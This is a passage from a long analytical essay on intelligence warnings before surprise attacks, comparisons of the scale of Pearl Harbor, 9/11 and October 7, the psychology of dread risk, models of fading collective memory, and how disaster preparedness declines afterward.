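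On October 5, the day before the war, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line, which *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes as a clear approach to managing risk. But Israel depended on its reserves, and its plans assumed 48 hours' notice to mobilize them.

Israel got much shorter notice. Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Egypt's president and Israel's best source in Egypt, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* records that Prime Minister Golda Meir received the news by telephone at 3:50 a.m. on October 6. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, the fighting began about ten hours later. Mobilization had taken about five hours to start, and by then the first reservists were only just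 reaching their bases.

Marwan's warning was precise, and Israel's leaders acted on it the same morning. It came too late to prevent the attack or to get the reserves in place, but it kept the surprise from being complete. Dahl's two conditions therefore need a third, enough time to act. Reinhold notes that Dahl examined only why the Americans failed to foresee this war, not how receptive Israel's leaders were.

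After the 1973 war, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended making more room for dissent within Israeli intelligence. Other proposals included a stronger foreign ministry research department and a central evaluation unit. Betts lists several of these, which Shlaim discusses in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, and matches each to an American institution that already existed or had been tried. The United States had still failed to foresee the war, which casts doubt on whether such reforms would prevent another failure. That evidence is weaker than it first seems, because the CIA had relied mostly on Israeli estimates.

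Fifty years later, on October 7, 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets at Israel from Gaza, broke through the border barrier, and took hostages. Israeli intelligence had already seen the plan, known as Jericho Wall. Copple writes that officials in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had dismissed it 14 months earlier as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative." They thought Hamas couldn't carry it out, and that fear of Israel's response would deter the group anyway. The Concept had involved much the same mistake of assuming that an enemy would judge its chances as Israelis did.

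Copple concludes that the same institutional faults had returned. This supports Betts's prediction that reforms wear away, and it is particularly telling because few failures had been studied as much as the one in 1973. The reforms may still have been useful, since any attacks they helped to prevent would be much less visible than the one they failed to prevent. Dahl could also point out that the plan described the method in detail but came too early to include a date, and that the officials who saw it were not receptive.

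### Planning for ambiguous warning

Roberta Wohlstetter's practical advice in her book on Pearl Harbor avoids much of this dispute. She thought governments should plan defenses that work even without warning, and decide in advance how to respond to ambiguous signals.

The threshold rule shows why this makes sense. A cheap measure needs only a small probability to justify it, and the cheapest are worth keeping in place permanently. In the example with the detector, different levels of risk justify different responses:

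| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than | The kind of measure this might justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information from the detector | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% of the loss it averts | Stronger cockpit doors |
| An alarm | About 1 in 57 | 1.8% | Fighters and gun crews on short notice |
| An alarm from the more precise source | About 2 in 3 | 64% | Mobilizing reserves |

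Copple similarly argues that today's military commanders should have plans they can begin on ambiguous warning, because a plan that requires certainty may start too late, as Israel's did in 1973. She describes a meeting at which American military planners spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan and came no closer to agreement.

Deciding in advance also helps with false alarms. If a commander has already agreed that a certain signal justifies a certain precaution, an officer who reports the signal does not have to stake their reputation on a prediction of war. Martin and Bellinger's proposal to hold fighters ready after any submarine attack is an example. The precaution has to be easy enough to repeat, and mild enough that the other side will not mistake it for preparations to attack.

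## Comparing the scale of the two attacks

The value of a precaution depends on the size of the loss it might prevent. Americans often describe a large loss as another Pearl Harbor or 9/11, but the size of each attack depends on how it is measured. The September 11 attacks killed about a quarter more people than Pearl Harbor, though Pearl Harbor killed a much larger share of the population. The wars that followed killed far more people than both attacks together.

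### Deaths in the attacks

| | Pearl Harbor | September 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,403 | 2,977 |
| US population that year | 133.4 million | 285.5 million |
| Deaths per million residents | 18.0 | 10.4 |
| Civilian share of the dead | 2–3% | 96% or more |

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Pearl Harbor Attack* gives the usual figure of 2,403 killed or missing, including 68 civilians. The National Park Service's *Honoring the People of Pearl Harbor* gives 2,390, including 49 civilians, some of whom died from American fire. Almost half of the dead were on one ship, the *Arizona*.

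The Pentagon Memorial's *Events of 9/11* lists 2,753 September 11 deaths in New York, 184 at the Pentagon and 40 on Flight 93, not counting the nineteen hijackers. The civilian share in the table is a minimum because the table counts all 125 people who died inside the Pentagon as military, though some were civilian employees. It counts the 403 firefighters and police officers who died in New York as civilians.

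The population figures come from the Census Bureau's table of yearly estimates, *Population*. The 1941 figure leaves out Hawaii, but Hawaii had so few people that including them would barely change the death rate. To kill the same share of the population as died at Pearl Harbor, the hijackers would have had to kill about 5,100 people.

Dust and smoke from the World Trade Center have made many more people ill. ABC News' *After thousands of deaths, first responders are still navigating health effects* (2026) reported that more than 9,400 people had died of 9/11-related illnesses, and cited data from the federal program that treats them. But the program does not track why its members die, according to the World Trade Center Health Program's *External Quarterly Program Summary* (2026). By June 2026 about 154,700 people had enrolled and 145,275 were still members. The difference is about 9,400,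 but it includes people who left the program alive. More than half of current members are 65 or older, so many of the deaths would have happened anyway. The dust has doubtless killed some of these people, but the enrollment data cannot show how many.

### Damage and the wars that followed

*Measuring the Effects of the September 11 Attack on New York City* (Bram, Orr and Rapaport, 2002) estimated that the attack cost the city between $33 billion and $36 billion through June 2002. Cleaning up the site and replacing or repairing property accounted for $21.6 billion, and lost wages for $3.6 billion to $6.4 billion.

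The remaining $7.8 billion was the future earnings of the people who died. The three economists, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, assumed that the average victim was 40, earned $127,000 a year and had 22 years left to work. They also assumed that pay would grow at the discount rate, so the lost earnings per death were 22 × $127,000, or about $2.8 million. This method assigns a larger loss to a banker's death than to a cleaner's, and no loss to a retired person's.

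Government agencies more often use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. In a tally for the 25th anniversary of 9/11, City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, used the Transportation Department's value from 2001, about $5.5 million in 2025 dollars. It valued the loss of life at over $16 billion and added $80 billion to $160 billion for the national economic slowdown, mostly from reduced air travel and tourism.

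Accounts of Pearl Harbor usually list the damage in ships and aircraft rather than dollars. A dollar figure would be hard to interpret, because the price of a battleship does not measure how much its loss harms a country in the first months of a war.

*A Failed Attack*, a popular history article from Today I Found Out, puts the death toll of the Second World War at about 85 million, which is at the high end of the usual estimates. More than 400,000 of the dead were American service members. But Pearl Harbor did not cause most of these deaths. The wars in China and the Soviet Union were already under way, and Japan's attack on the Philippines would probably have brought the United States in anyway.

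September 11 played a larger part than Pearl Harbor in causing the wars that followed. *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), from Brown University's Costs of War Project, estimates that violence in Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria, Yemen and elsewhere had killed 905,000 to 940,000 people by 2023, including at least 408,000 civilians. Even 905,000 is about 300 times the number killed in the attacks. The project attributes another 3.6 to 3.8 million deaths to indirect effects such as disease and malnutrition, though it acknowledges that the precise number is unknown. The invasion of Afghanistan was a direct response to the attacks, but the link to Iraq is much more disputed, and the wars in Syria and Yemen also had local causes.

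Estimates of what the response cost the United States vary mainly with what they include. The New York Times (2011) surveyed earlier estimates and arrived at $3.3 trillion, or about $7 million for every dollar al-Qaeda spent on the attacks. City Journal counts direct military spending of $1.2 trillion in Afghanistan and another $1.2 trillion in Iraq and Syria, plus more than $1 trillion for homeland security. The Costs of War Project's total through 2021 is higher, at $8 trillion, because it also includes interest on war debt, future care for veterans and increases in the Pentagon's regular budget. By any of these counts, the United States spent far more on its response than it lost in the attacks.

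### The attacks as units of measurement

History News Network's *How Do the Losses Suffered on 9-11 Compare with Other U.S. Tragedies?*, a chart that lists American deaths in battles and disasters, is an early example of using the attacks as a yardstick. Comparisons across countries usually also adjust for population. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, people commonly claimed that this equaled about fourteen 9/11s relative to Israel's small population.

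Israel then had about 9.7 million people and the United States about 335 million, or 34.5 times as many. Multiplying the 1,200 deaths in Israel by 34.5 gives 41,400, which is 13.9 times the 2,977 deaths on 9/11.

This calculation scales the Israeli deaths to the American population of 2023 but divides by a death toll from 2001, when the United States had about 50 million fewer people. The October 7 attack killed about 124 people per million Israelis, and the September 11 attacks killed 10.4 per million Americans. Relative to population, October 7 was therefore about twelve times as deadly.

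Adjusting for population makes sense when measuring how widely a loss is felt. If everyone knew 500 people and the victims were a random sample of the population, about half a percent of Americans would have known someone who died on September 11, while about 6 percent of Israelis would have known someone who died on October 7. Real victims are not a random sample, so the loss is greater in some places than others. A national average understates the scale of the Pearl Harbor disaster for Hawaii, which had only about 420,000 residents in 1940.

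The population adjustment does not measure how bad the deaths were. An attack that killed 1,200 people in India would come to less than a tenth of a 9/11, but few people would call it a lesser crime than the attack in Israel. The unit also stops being informative when the multiple is very large. The Costs of War Project's *Findings* cites a count by Gaza's health ministry of 67,075 people killed there by October 3, 2025. Gaza had about 2.2 million people before the war, so this would be nearly 3,000 9/11s, which is too many to picture. It would also compare two years of war with an attack that lasted one morning.

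The choice of period also affected comparisons with COVID-19. In December 2020, daily deaths from the disease in the United States began to exceed 3,000 on some days, and many people pointed out that this was more than on September 11. Adjusted for population, it was slightly less, since the equivalent of 9/11 would have been about 3,450 deaths. But the daily toll stayed near 3,000 for weeks that winter, which a comparison with one day leaves out. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would narrow the gap, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people, whereas the New York Fed's economists took 40 as the average age of the workers who died on September 11.

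The US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, used the attacks differently when he said on April 5, 2020, that the coming week would be "our Pearl Harbor moment, our 9/11 moment." Fewer Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day than had died in either attack. Adams wanted the public to expect a terrible week and stay at home. The comparison conveyed the seriousness well, but it was a poor guide to what people should do. Heilbrunn (2026) recalls in *9/11 Was No Pearl Harbor* that after September 11, President Bush urged Americans to travel and told them to "get down to Disney World in Florida."

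### Why the response does not follow the death toll

American roads had about 2,500 to 3,500 fatal crashes a month in the late 1990s, so traffic killed roughly as many people each month as the hijackers did in 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, uses the term *dread risk* for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. People avoid such risks much more than dangers that kill as many people gradually. Preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, but few people who learn this avoid hospitals.

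The psychologist Paul Slovic did much of the basic research on dread. His 1987 article, *Perception of Risk*, summarizes work in which he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while risk experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely, but the other groups' did not.

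To find out what else mattered, the researchers had people rate many hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, how well scientists understood the danger and whether it could kill many people at once. Two factors accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which combined lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and the other was how unfamiliar the hazard was. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

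September 11 was high on both factors and also unusually visible. In Interaksyon's *The failure to stop 9/11 was a catastrophe* (2026), the terrorism scholar Greg Barton notes that hundreds of millions of people watched it on live television, whereas it took Hollywood films to convey the horror of Pearl Harbor. But the United States went to war within a day of Pearl Harbor, so a strong response does not require live pictures.

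Intent probably mattered more than visibility in both cases, and it is a better reason for a strong response. A successful attack shows that an enemy is able and willing to kill and may do so again, whereas a road death does not make another one more likely. A government that bases its response on the deaths it expects, rather than on past ones, will reasonably treat 3,000 murders differently from 3,000 accidents.

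In a 1997 experiment, Slovic and his colleagues asked students to judge aid programs that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. The students valued the program more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Describing October 7 as fourteen 9/11s appeals to the same habit of judging deaths as a proportion of the population. This habit may be reasonable for judging how deeply an attack shakes a society, but it is a mistake when deciding how many people to save.

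In a 2007 study, Slovic and two colleagues paid people $5 for an unrelated survey and then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the girl's story. The donations were small, and other things also influence national policy, but the results help explain why a death toll alone rarely moves people as much as a single event they can picture.

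### When the response does more harm

Gigerenzer argues that fear of flying after September 11 led to about 1,600 American deaths on the roads. Compared with a year earlier, passenger air travel was down 20 percent in October 2001, 17 percent in November and 12 percent in December. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving about 1 percent more on rural interstate highways than in the previous year. In the last three months of 2001 they drove 5.2 percent more, which fits a shift from flying to long car journeys. The increase disappeared after a year.

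Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes for each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the monthly counts in early 2001 had been that much higher. Compared with this baseline, there were 317 extra fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002, or 1,505 in all. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths. That is more than six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

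The main weakness of the estimate is that nobody knows whether the people in these crashes would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of Gigerenzer's earlier work, discusses whether he committed the *ecological fallacy*, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals. The estimated effect also depends on the baseline, and estimates for the last three months of 2001 alone range from about 350 deaths to about 1,000. Slower airport security may have put some people off flying as much as fear did. Still, road deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most, so the attacks probably caused some additional deaths.

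Other countries reacted differently. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found that Londoners used the Underground less after the July 2005 bombings, and examined whether switching to bicycles led to more injuries. The harm from avoiding a danger therefore depends on how dangerous the alternative is.

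The political scientist John Mueller makes a similar case against much of the government's response. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), he and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks the extra spending on homeland security would have to face before it paid for itself. If C is the extra yearly cost, L is the loss from one attack and r is the share of the risk that the spending removes, then:

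Attacks needed per year = C ÷ (r × L)

They put C at $75 billion, r at 45 percent and L at $100 million, a rough figure for a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The spending would then be worthwhile only if there were at least 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

The result is very different for an attack as large as September 11, and it depends on what counts as a loss. By City Journal's figures, extra spending is about $60 billion a year and direct losses were around $150 billion. Using Mueller and Stewart's figure of a 45 percent reduction in risk, the spending would be justified only if the country otherwise faced about one such attack a year. If losses also include the $2.4 trillion that City Journal counts for the wars, one attack every nineteen years would be enough.

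City Journal argues that a vigorous response was justified and probably inevitable, so preventing an attack also saves the cost of responding to it. Mueller's side can answer that the government chose those wars, and that restraint after an attack would save the money more cheaply than prevention would. Neither argument is fully convincing, because the United States could hardly have ignored 2,977 murders, but it did not have to respond on the scale it did.

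Defenders of the spending also say it has kept losses low. Farley raises this possibility in 19FortyFive but leaves open whether the expected catastrophes "were prevented or simply never all that likely." The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) argues that many successes go unreported, partly because agencies must protect their sources. That is plausible, but the committee oversees the agencies it is defending, and outsiders cannot check secret successes.

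Low losses in the past are a poor guide to the danger. An economist who relied on al-Qaeda's record in August 2001 would have found most precautions too expensive. But low losses do not always mean that security worked. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab carried a bomb onto a flight to Detroit, although the CIA and the new National Counterterrorism Center already had information about him. The passengers survived because the device failed to detonate. Dahl's collection of failed plots is good evidence that ordinary police work is effective, but police work accounts for only a small part of US security spending since 2001.

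## How a society's memory of a catastrophe fades

On the evening of September 11, 2001, President Bush told Americans, "None of us will ever forget this day." Most people who were old enough to follow the news still say they remember it. But by 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *9/11 memories remain vivid in the U.S. 25 years later* (Kiley, 2026), one American adult in ten had been born after 2001. These adults could know about the attacks only from others. A country can remember an event long after the last witness has died, but what it remembers may change.

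### Collective memory

*Collective memory* is what a group retains of its past. The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs proposed the concept in 1925, but scholars in the humanities and social sciences took a renewed interest in memory only in the 1980s (Erll, 2011, *Memory in Culture*). Halbwachs thought people remember as members of families, neighborhoods, professions, parties and nations, and called a purely individual memory "an abstraction almost devoid of meaning." A sailor's family, the Navy and the country can therefore each have their own memory of Pearl Harbor.

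The German scholar Jan Assmann divided collective memory into two kinds. *Communicative memory* is what people who lived through an event pass on by talking, among themselves and to those who know them. *Cultural memory* is what texts, monuments, schools and ceremonies preserve after the witnesses are gone. In *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*, Assmann cites oral history research showing that communicative memory reaches back about 80 years, and 100 at most. Pearl Harbor passed the 80-year mark in 2021, and September 11 will pass it in 2081.

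The two kinds of memory overlap from the start. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (Candia and Uzzi, 2020) uses New York after September 11 as an example. Within days, people met in small groups of close friends to talk about what had happened to them. Newspaper articles, makeshift memorials, books and official ceremonies then served as reminders.

A society can keep a record of a catastrophe without remembering it. Candia and Uzzi borrow a distinction between the *canon*, the part of the past that people actively circulate, and the *archive*, the part they only store. The sinking of the *Arizona* is in the American canon, while the record of the congressional committee's Pearl Harbor hearings is in the archive, where few people have reason to read it.

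### The event, the warnings and the lessons

A society can remember that a catastrophe happened, that there were warnings, and what people should do differently next time. The event is the easiest to pass on. People who watched the 2001 attacks on television could describe them to their children.

Most of the warnings were secret, so hardly anyone outside the government saw them. The public learned about MAGIC and the Phoenix memo from investigators and journalists months or years afterward, so public memory of the warnings depended on records from the beginning. The warnings also didn't fit well into the story that White found Americans telling on September 11, in which an attack comes out of nowhere. Lessons are even harder to pass on, because they depend on an explanation of what went wrong, and the official inquiries into Pearl Harbor could not agree on one.

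Change Research's *Voter Views on September 11, 25 Years Later* (2026) surveyed 2,045 registered voters. Two-thirds thought it at least somewhat likely that some people in the federal government had specific warnings of the attacks and chose to ignore them. Many Americans evidently remember that there were warnings, but this version is cruder than the 9/11 Commission's account of vague threat reports and mishandled leads. The question may have encouraged it, since someone who dimly recalled the August 6 briefing would probably have agreed.

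The voters were divided on the lessons of September 11. Thirty-one percent said the country should have put more resources into fighting terrorism over the past 20 years, 31 percent said about the same, and 25 percent said fewer. These answers reflect disagreement rather than forgetting, since a person can remember the attacks well and still think the government overreacted.

### A model of fading attention

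In 2019 Cristian Candia and four colleagues turned the distinction between communicative and cultural memory into a mathematical model, which Candia and Uzzi also use. An event begins with an amount of attention N, all of it in communicative memory. People lose interest at rate p, while attention moves into cultural memory at rate r as they write things down and build memorials. Cultural memory then loses attention at rate q. If u is the attention in communicative memory and v the attention in cultural memory, then:

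du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Solving these equations and adding u and v gives the total attention after t years:

S(t) = N[(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + re^(−qt)] ÷ (p + r − q)

The first term inside the brackets shrinks quickly and the second slowly. For illustration, suppose the yearly rates are p = 0.2, r = 0.02 and q = 0.01:

| Years since the event | Communicative memory | Cultural memory | Total attention remaining |
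|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 8% | 19% |
| 25 | Less than 1% | 7% | 8% |
| 85 | Almost none | 4% | 4% |

After about 12 years, cultural memory accounts for most of the remaining attention. By year 25 it accounts for nearly all of it, and what remains then takes about 69 years to halve. Only 9 percent of the original attention, r ÷ (p + r), ever reaches cultural memory. If people doubled r, the rate at which attention passes into cultural memory, by writing more books and building more museums, 14 percent of the original attention would remain after 25 years instead of 8 percent.

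The 2019 team tested the model on citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million patents, and on the online popularity of songs, films and athletes' biographies. None of these rates come from data on Pearl Harbor or 9/11. Popular things attract attention partly because they are already popular, so the team compared items that had been about equally successful. The model fitted the data better than the simpler curves in earlier research. Communicative memory lasted longest for the athletes, at 20 to 30 years, and shortest for music, at about 5.6 years.

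For papers and patents, the team could follow citations from year to year. For songs, films and athletes, it could only compare the attention that old and new items were getting at about the same time. That comparison works only if attention to the new items will fade as it did for the old ones.

Later researchers have proposed different curves. West, Leskovec and Potts counted mentions of 2,362 public figures in the year before and the year after their deaths (*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, 2021). In their model, communicative memory follows a power law, at^(−b), and cultural memory is a constant, c. The model fitted the average pattern better than eight alternatives, including the 2019 model. In the news, communicative memory fell below cultural memory after 14 days.

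Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, studied Wikipedia page views for earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and deaths of notable people. They modeled the decline in views as a fast exponential phase followed by a slow power-law phase. For terrorist attacks, the switch typically came 11 days after the peak. Their model fit the 123 attacks they analyzed only slightly better than the 2019 curve did, with a median R² of 0.757 against 0.753.

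The choice of curve matters in the long run because an event in exponential decline loses the same fraction of its remaining attention every year, while in a power law that fraction shrinks as the event gets older. With the exponent of 0.33 that Igarashi and colleagues found for terrorist attacks, page views in the slow phase halve each time the event's age grows about eightfold. Page views would halve between day 100 and roughly day 820, then not again until the event was 18 years old. But the data covered only 300 days, so this is not a reliable forecast.

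The changeover takes about two weeks in one set of data and up to 30 years in another, while Assmann's communicative memory lasts 80 years or more, so these cannot all be measures of the same process. The fast part of West and colleagues' curve is a burst of news coverage, which is little evidence of what grandparents tell their grandchildren.

Page views and citations are also indirect evidence of memory. Someone who remembers Pearl Harbor well doesn't need to look it up, and even people who read a Wikipedia article on the first day are consulting a record. A page view doesn't show whether the reader wanted the death toll or the warnings.

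In the 2019 model, total attention can only fall, but real memories sometimes revive, partly because of anniversaries. West and colleagues saw a small second peak 365 days after the deaths. Igarashi and colleagues stopped at 300 days to exclude such a peak, which made the curves easier to fit but left out anniversaries, one of the main ways societies remember disasters.

### What each generation remembers

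In 1985, researchers at the University of Michigan began asking Americans to name one or two national or world events or changes since about 1930 that seemed especially important. *Generations and Collective Memories* (Schuman and Scott, 1989) reported that different generations named different events, mostly from their own adolescence or early adulthood.

The usual explanation is that the first big public event people experience becomes the standard for judging later ones. Young children hardly notice such events, and older adults have already lived through others. *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories* (Schuman and Rodgers, 2004) reports that in 1985, the odds of naming President Kennedy's assassination were about three times as high for people who had been between 12 and 29 when it happened as for everyone else, after adjusting for education, gender and race. The paper also predicted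 that September 11 would "stick" best with people who had been between 10 and 30 in 2001.

Schuman and Corning (2016), in *The Conversion of Generational Effects into Collective Memories*, tested the prediction with a 2015 survey of 491 adults. Among respondents who were 10 to 30 in 2001, 36 percent named the September 11 attacks, compared with 17 percent of older people and 20 percent of younger ones. Only 35 respondents had been under 10, so the comparison with that group is unreliable, but the difference from older people is clear. That difference is also more surprising, because older adults had followed the news in 2001 and presumably understood it at least as well as teenagers did.

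The older group still remembered September 11. The question measures importance rather than knowledge and allows only two answers. When Pew asked people in 2016 to name the ten events in their lifetimes that had most affected the country, 76 percent named the attacks, according to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* (2026).

The age pattern can last for decades. In 1985, 2001 and 2015, people who had been young during the Vietnam War were the most likely to mention it. A society's priorities therefore change partly because new generations replace old ones. But this replacement is too slow to explain every change. Between 1985 and 2000, the share of Americans naming Vietnam fell from 19.6 to 7.6 percent. Schuman and Rodgers attribute this mainly to the end of communism, which had replaced Vietnam among the events people thought of first.

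How directly an event affected people also matters. When researchers put a similar question to residents of Yokohama in 1991, 63 percent named the Second World War, in which American bombers had attacked the city. More than 90 percent of those old enough to have lived through the war named it. In the months after September 11, 47 percent of Americans, most of whom had seen the attacks only on television, named that event.

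### How accurate the memories are

Since 2002, Pew has asked Americans whether they remember exactly where they were or what they were doing when they heard about the 9/11 attacks. In its telephone surveys, 97 percent said yes in both 2002 and 2011, and 91 percent did in 2016 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In online surveys, the figure was 84 percent in 2021 and 83 percent in 2026. Some of the decline is probably due to the change of method, and some to the inclusion of adults who were small children in 2001. Among those who were at least 10 at the time, 93 percent still said yes in 2026.

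These figures don't measure the accuracy of people's memories, only their confidence in them. The psychologist William Hirst and his colleagues tracked people's memories of September 11 for ten years. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of memory research, reports that in the first three years people forgot much about how they had heard the news. Their accounts were then mostly stable, though not necessarily accurate, and they remained confident throughout.

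Hirst's team found evidence that media coverage, and the conversations it started, corrected people's mistakes about the attacks. Nothing similar could correct a mistaken memory of where someone heard the news. So even among witnesses, what looks like communicative memory depends partly on records. Coverage can correct only the facts that journalists keep repeating, and they mention the number of planes every September but seldom the CIA's cables about Kuala Lumpur.

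### Pearl Harbor after 85 years

During the war, "Remember Pearl Harbor" was a slogan for mobilizing the country. Historian Emily Rosenberg's *A Date Which Will Live* (2003) traces how the memory of the attack faded in the following decades and revived around 1991 and 2001. The first revival coincided with the fiftieth anniversary, when a sailor who was 20 during the attack would have been 70. The second began in May 2001, before September 11, with the release of a Hollywood film.

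In the Michigan surveys, the share of Americans naming the Second World War fell from 26.0 percent in 1985 to 19.7 percent in the survey that ended in July 2001, then rose to 28.2 percent in the survey that began that November. Schuman and Rodgers suggest that the many comparisons between September 11 and Pearl Harbor may have caused the rise, and doubt that recent war films could explain such a quick rise. The surveys had no separate question about Pearl Harbor, so this evidence is indirect.

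Over the same months, the share naming the end of communism, then only a decade past, dropped from 10.6 to 3.2 percent, while the share naming an event sixty years old rose. The age of an event is therefore a poor guide to how much people think about it. A new event can revive the memory of an older one it resembles, at least for a while.

By December 2026 only about ten survivors of the Pearl Harbor attack were still alive, all at least 100 years old, according to ABC News' *Americans observe 85th anniversary of Pearl Harbor attack* (2026). One of the oldest, Freeman Johnson, had died the month before at 106. No survivors attended the 2025 ceremony in Hawaii. The only earlier ceremony without them was in 2020, when the pandemic closed the event to the public.

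At the 85th anniversary of Pearl Harbor, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told the crowd in Hawaii that this and future generations had a duty to keep the veterans' stories alive. Associated Press' *Americans observe the 85th anniversary of Pearl Harbor attack* (2026) reports that Burgum's voice broke as he spoke of his father, who had joined the Navy within a month of the attack. This is secondhand communicative memory, which people like Burgum can sustain for some decades after the last survivor dies.

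In Washington, people read aloud the names of the dead, which organizers expected to take about three hours. The military was also starting a project to identify 86 sets of remains believed to be from the *Arizona*. Commemorations like these help people remember the event and those who died in it, but they are less suited to preserving the warnings, since few families would want them to cover which officer had read which intercept.

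### September 11 after 25 years

September 11 is at a much earlier stage. In Kiley's figures, which average neighboring ages, 54 percent of 30-year-olds remember the moment they heard the news, compared with 75 percent of 32-year-olds and 93 percent of 38-year-olds. Many witnesses will be alive for another half-century, but their share of the population is already shrinking. In 2022, about one in four Americans, including children, had been born after the attacks. The head of the research group More in Common told The Washington Times (2022) that the share would pass one-half within 20 years.

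Most of these younger people depend on schools. Among adults born after 2001, 60 percent first learned about the attacks in class or through schoolwork, and only 16 percent from family or friends. From Assmann's account, we would expect more talk at home this early, while nearly all their parents can remember the day. But the survey asked only where people first heard of the attacks, so they may have heard much more at home later.

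Newer events can also come to seem more important than the attacks. When a September 2026 poll asked Americans to name up to five of the most important historic events of their lifetimes, September 11 still ranked ahead of COVID-19, which 31 percent named, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Sept. 11 stands among the most historic events in Americans' lifetimes* (2026). But The Journal's *Sept. 11 ranks among the most historic events in many Americans' lifetimes* (2026) reports that among adults under 35, about half named the pandemic and only a third named the attacks. That fits the pattern Schuman and Scott found, although some of these adults were not yet born in 2001.

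The Michigan surveys have no comparable figures for the same number of years after Pearl Harbor, because they began 44 years after the attack. By then, people who wanted to know about the warnings could read Wohlstetter, the congressional hearings and many conspiracy theories. Americans who study September 11 have a similar choice. In the Change Research survey, 33 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that someone had planted explosives in the Twin Towers. The share was 40 percent among those aged 18 to 34 and 23 percent among those 65 and older. Many of the younger group cannot remember the day, which may make the theory easier to believe. But younger people may also be more suspicious of official accounts in general, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

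## How preparedness declines after a catastrophe

On August 31, 2026, eleven days before the 25th anniversary of September 11, the House Intelligence Committee reported that Congress had let one of the government's main surveillance authorities expire. Congress had not forgotten the attacks, and the report opened by honoring the people who died in them.

*Preparedness* is the money, rules, staff, equipment and habits that a society keeps ready for a future event. It can decline because people forget the last event, or even while they remember it well. A memorial needs little more than upkeep, but a stockpile needs new funding every year, and new staff need training as the old ones leave. Surveys of what people remember are therefore a poor guide to how well protected they are. Where they build and what they insure are better guides.

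### Floods

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied how seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845 affected where people in the Czech lands founded settlements. They measured the height above the nearest watercourse of the 1,293 settlements founded in the 25 years before each flood or the 50 years after it. In the first 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 they returned to about the old height, and the following two generations also built at that height. Fanta and his colleagues concluded that respect for floods depends on living witnesses, and that written chronicles did not affect where people built.

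The evidence for forgetting is weaker than that conclusion suggests. New settlements also moved uphill in the rest of the country, the intended comparison area, and they moved further there than along the Vltava. The researchers reply that many of the same floods hit other rivers too. That is plausible, but it leaves them without an unflooded area to compare. For 252 settlements, they could also check whether the site was on land that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. The share of new settlements on such land did not change significantly after the floods.

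Fanta and colleagues also acknowledge that people needed water every day and faced an extreme flood only once in several generations. Someone founding a settlement who knew all about the last flood might still have chosen the riverbank.

Flood insurance in the United States is a cleaner test, because neither the danger nor the price changes much after a flood. The federal government sets rates nationally, whether or not a particular house has flooded, and owners decide each year whether to buy. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined records of these policies with records of 643 flood disasters over 18 years. After a flood, policies per person in the affected communities peaked at 9 percent above normal. They then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Policies rose and fell in the same way after a second flood.

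Well-informed owners would not behave like this, because most communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little to them. Gallagher simulated owners who learned from the whole record since 1958, and the simulated owners' estimates of the risk did not follow the actual pattern of insurance purchases.

One explanation for the decline in insurance is that residents forget past floods. Another is that newcomers, who consider only the floods they have lived through, replace the people who remember, so a town can become less prepared even if no one forgets. Coverage declined faster where the population was growing, which supports the second explanation.

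People in unflooded communities also bought more flood insurance if they shared a television market with a flooded community, though the increase was a third as large as in the flooded community. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own, so they were responding to the news more than to their own risk.

The increase was modest even at its peak. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance, so most owners of these properties have no policy to let lapse.

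### What voters reward

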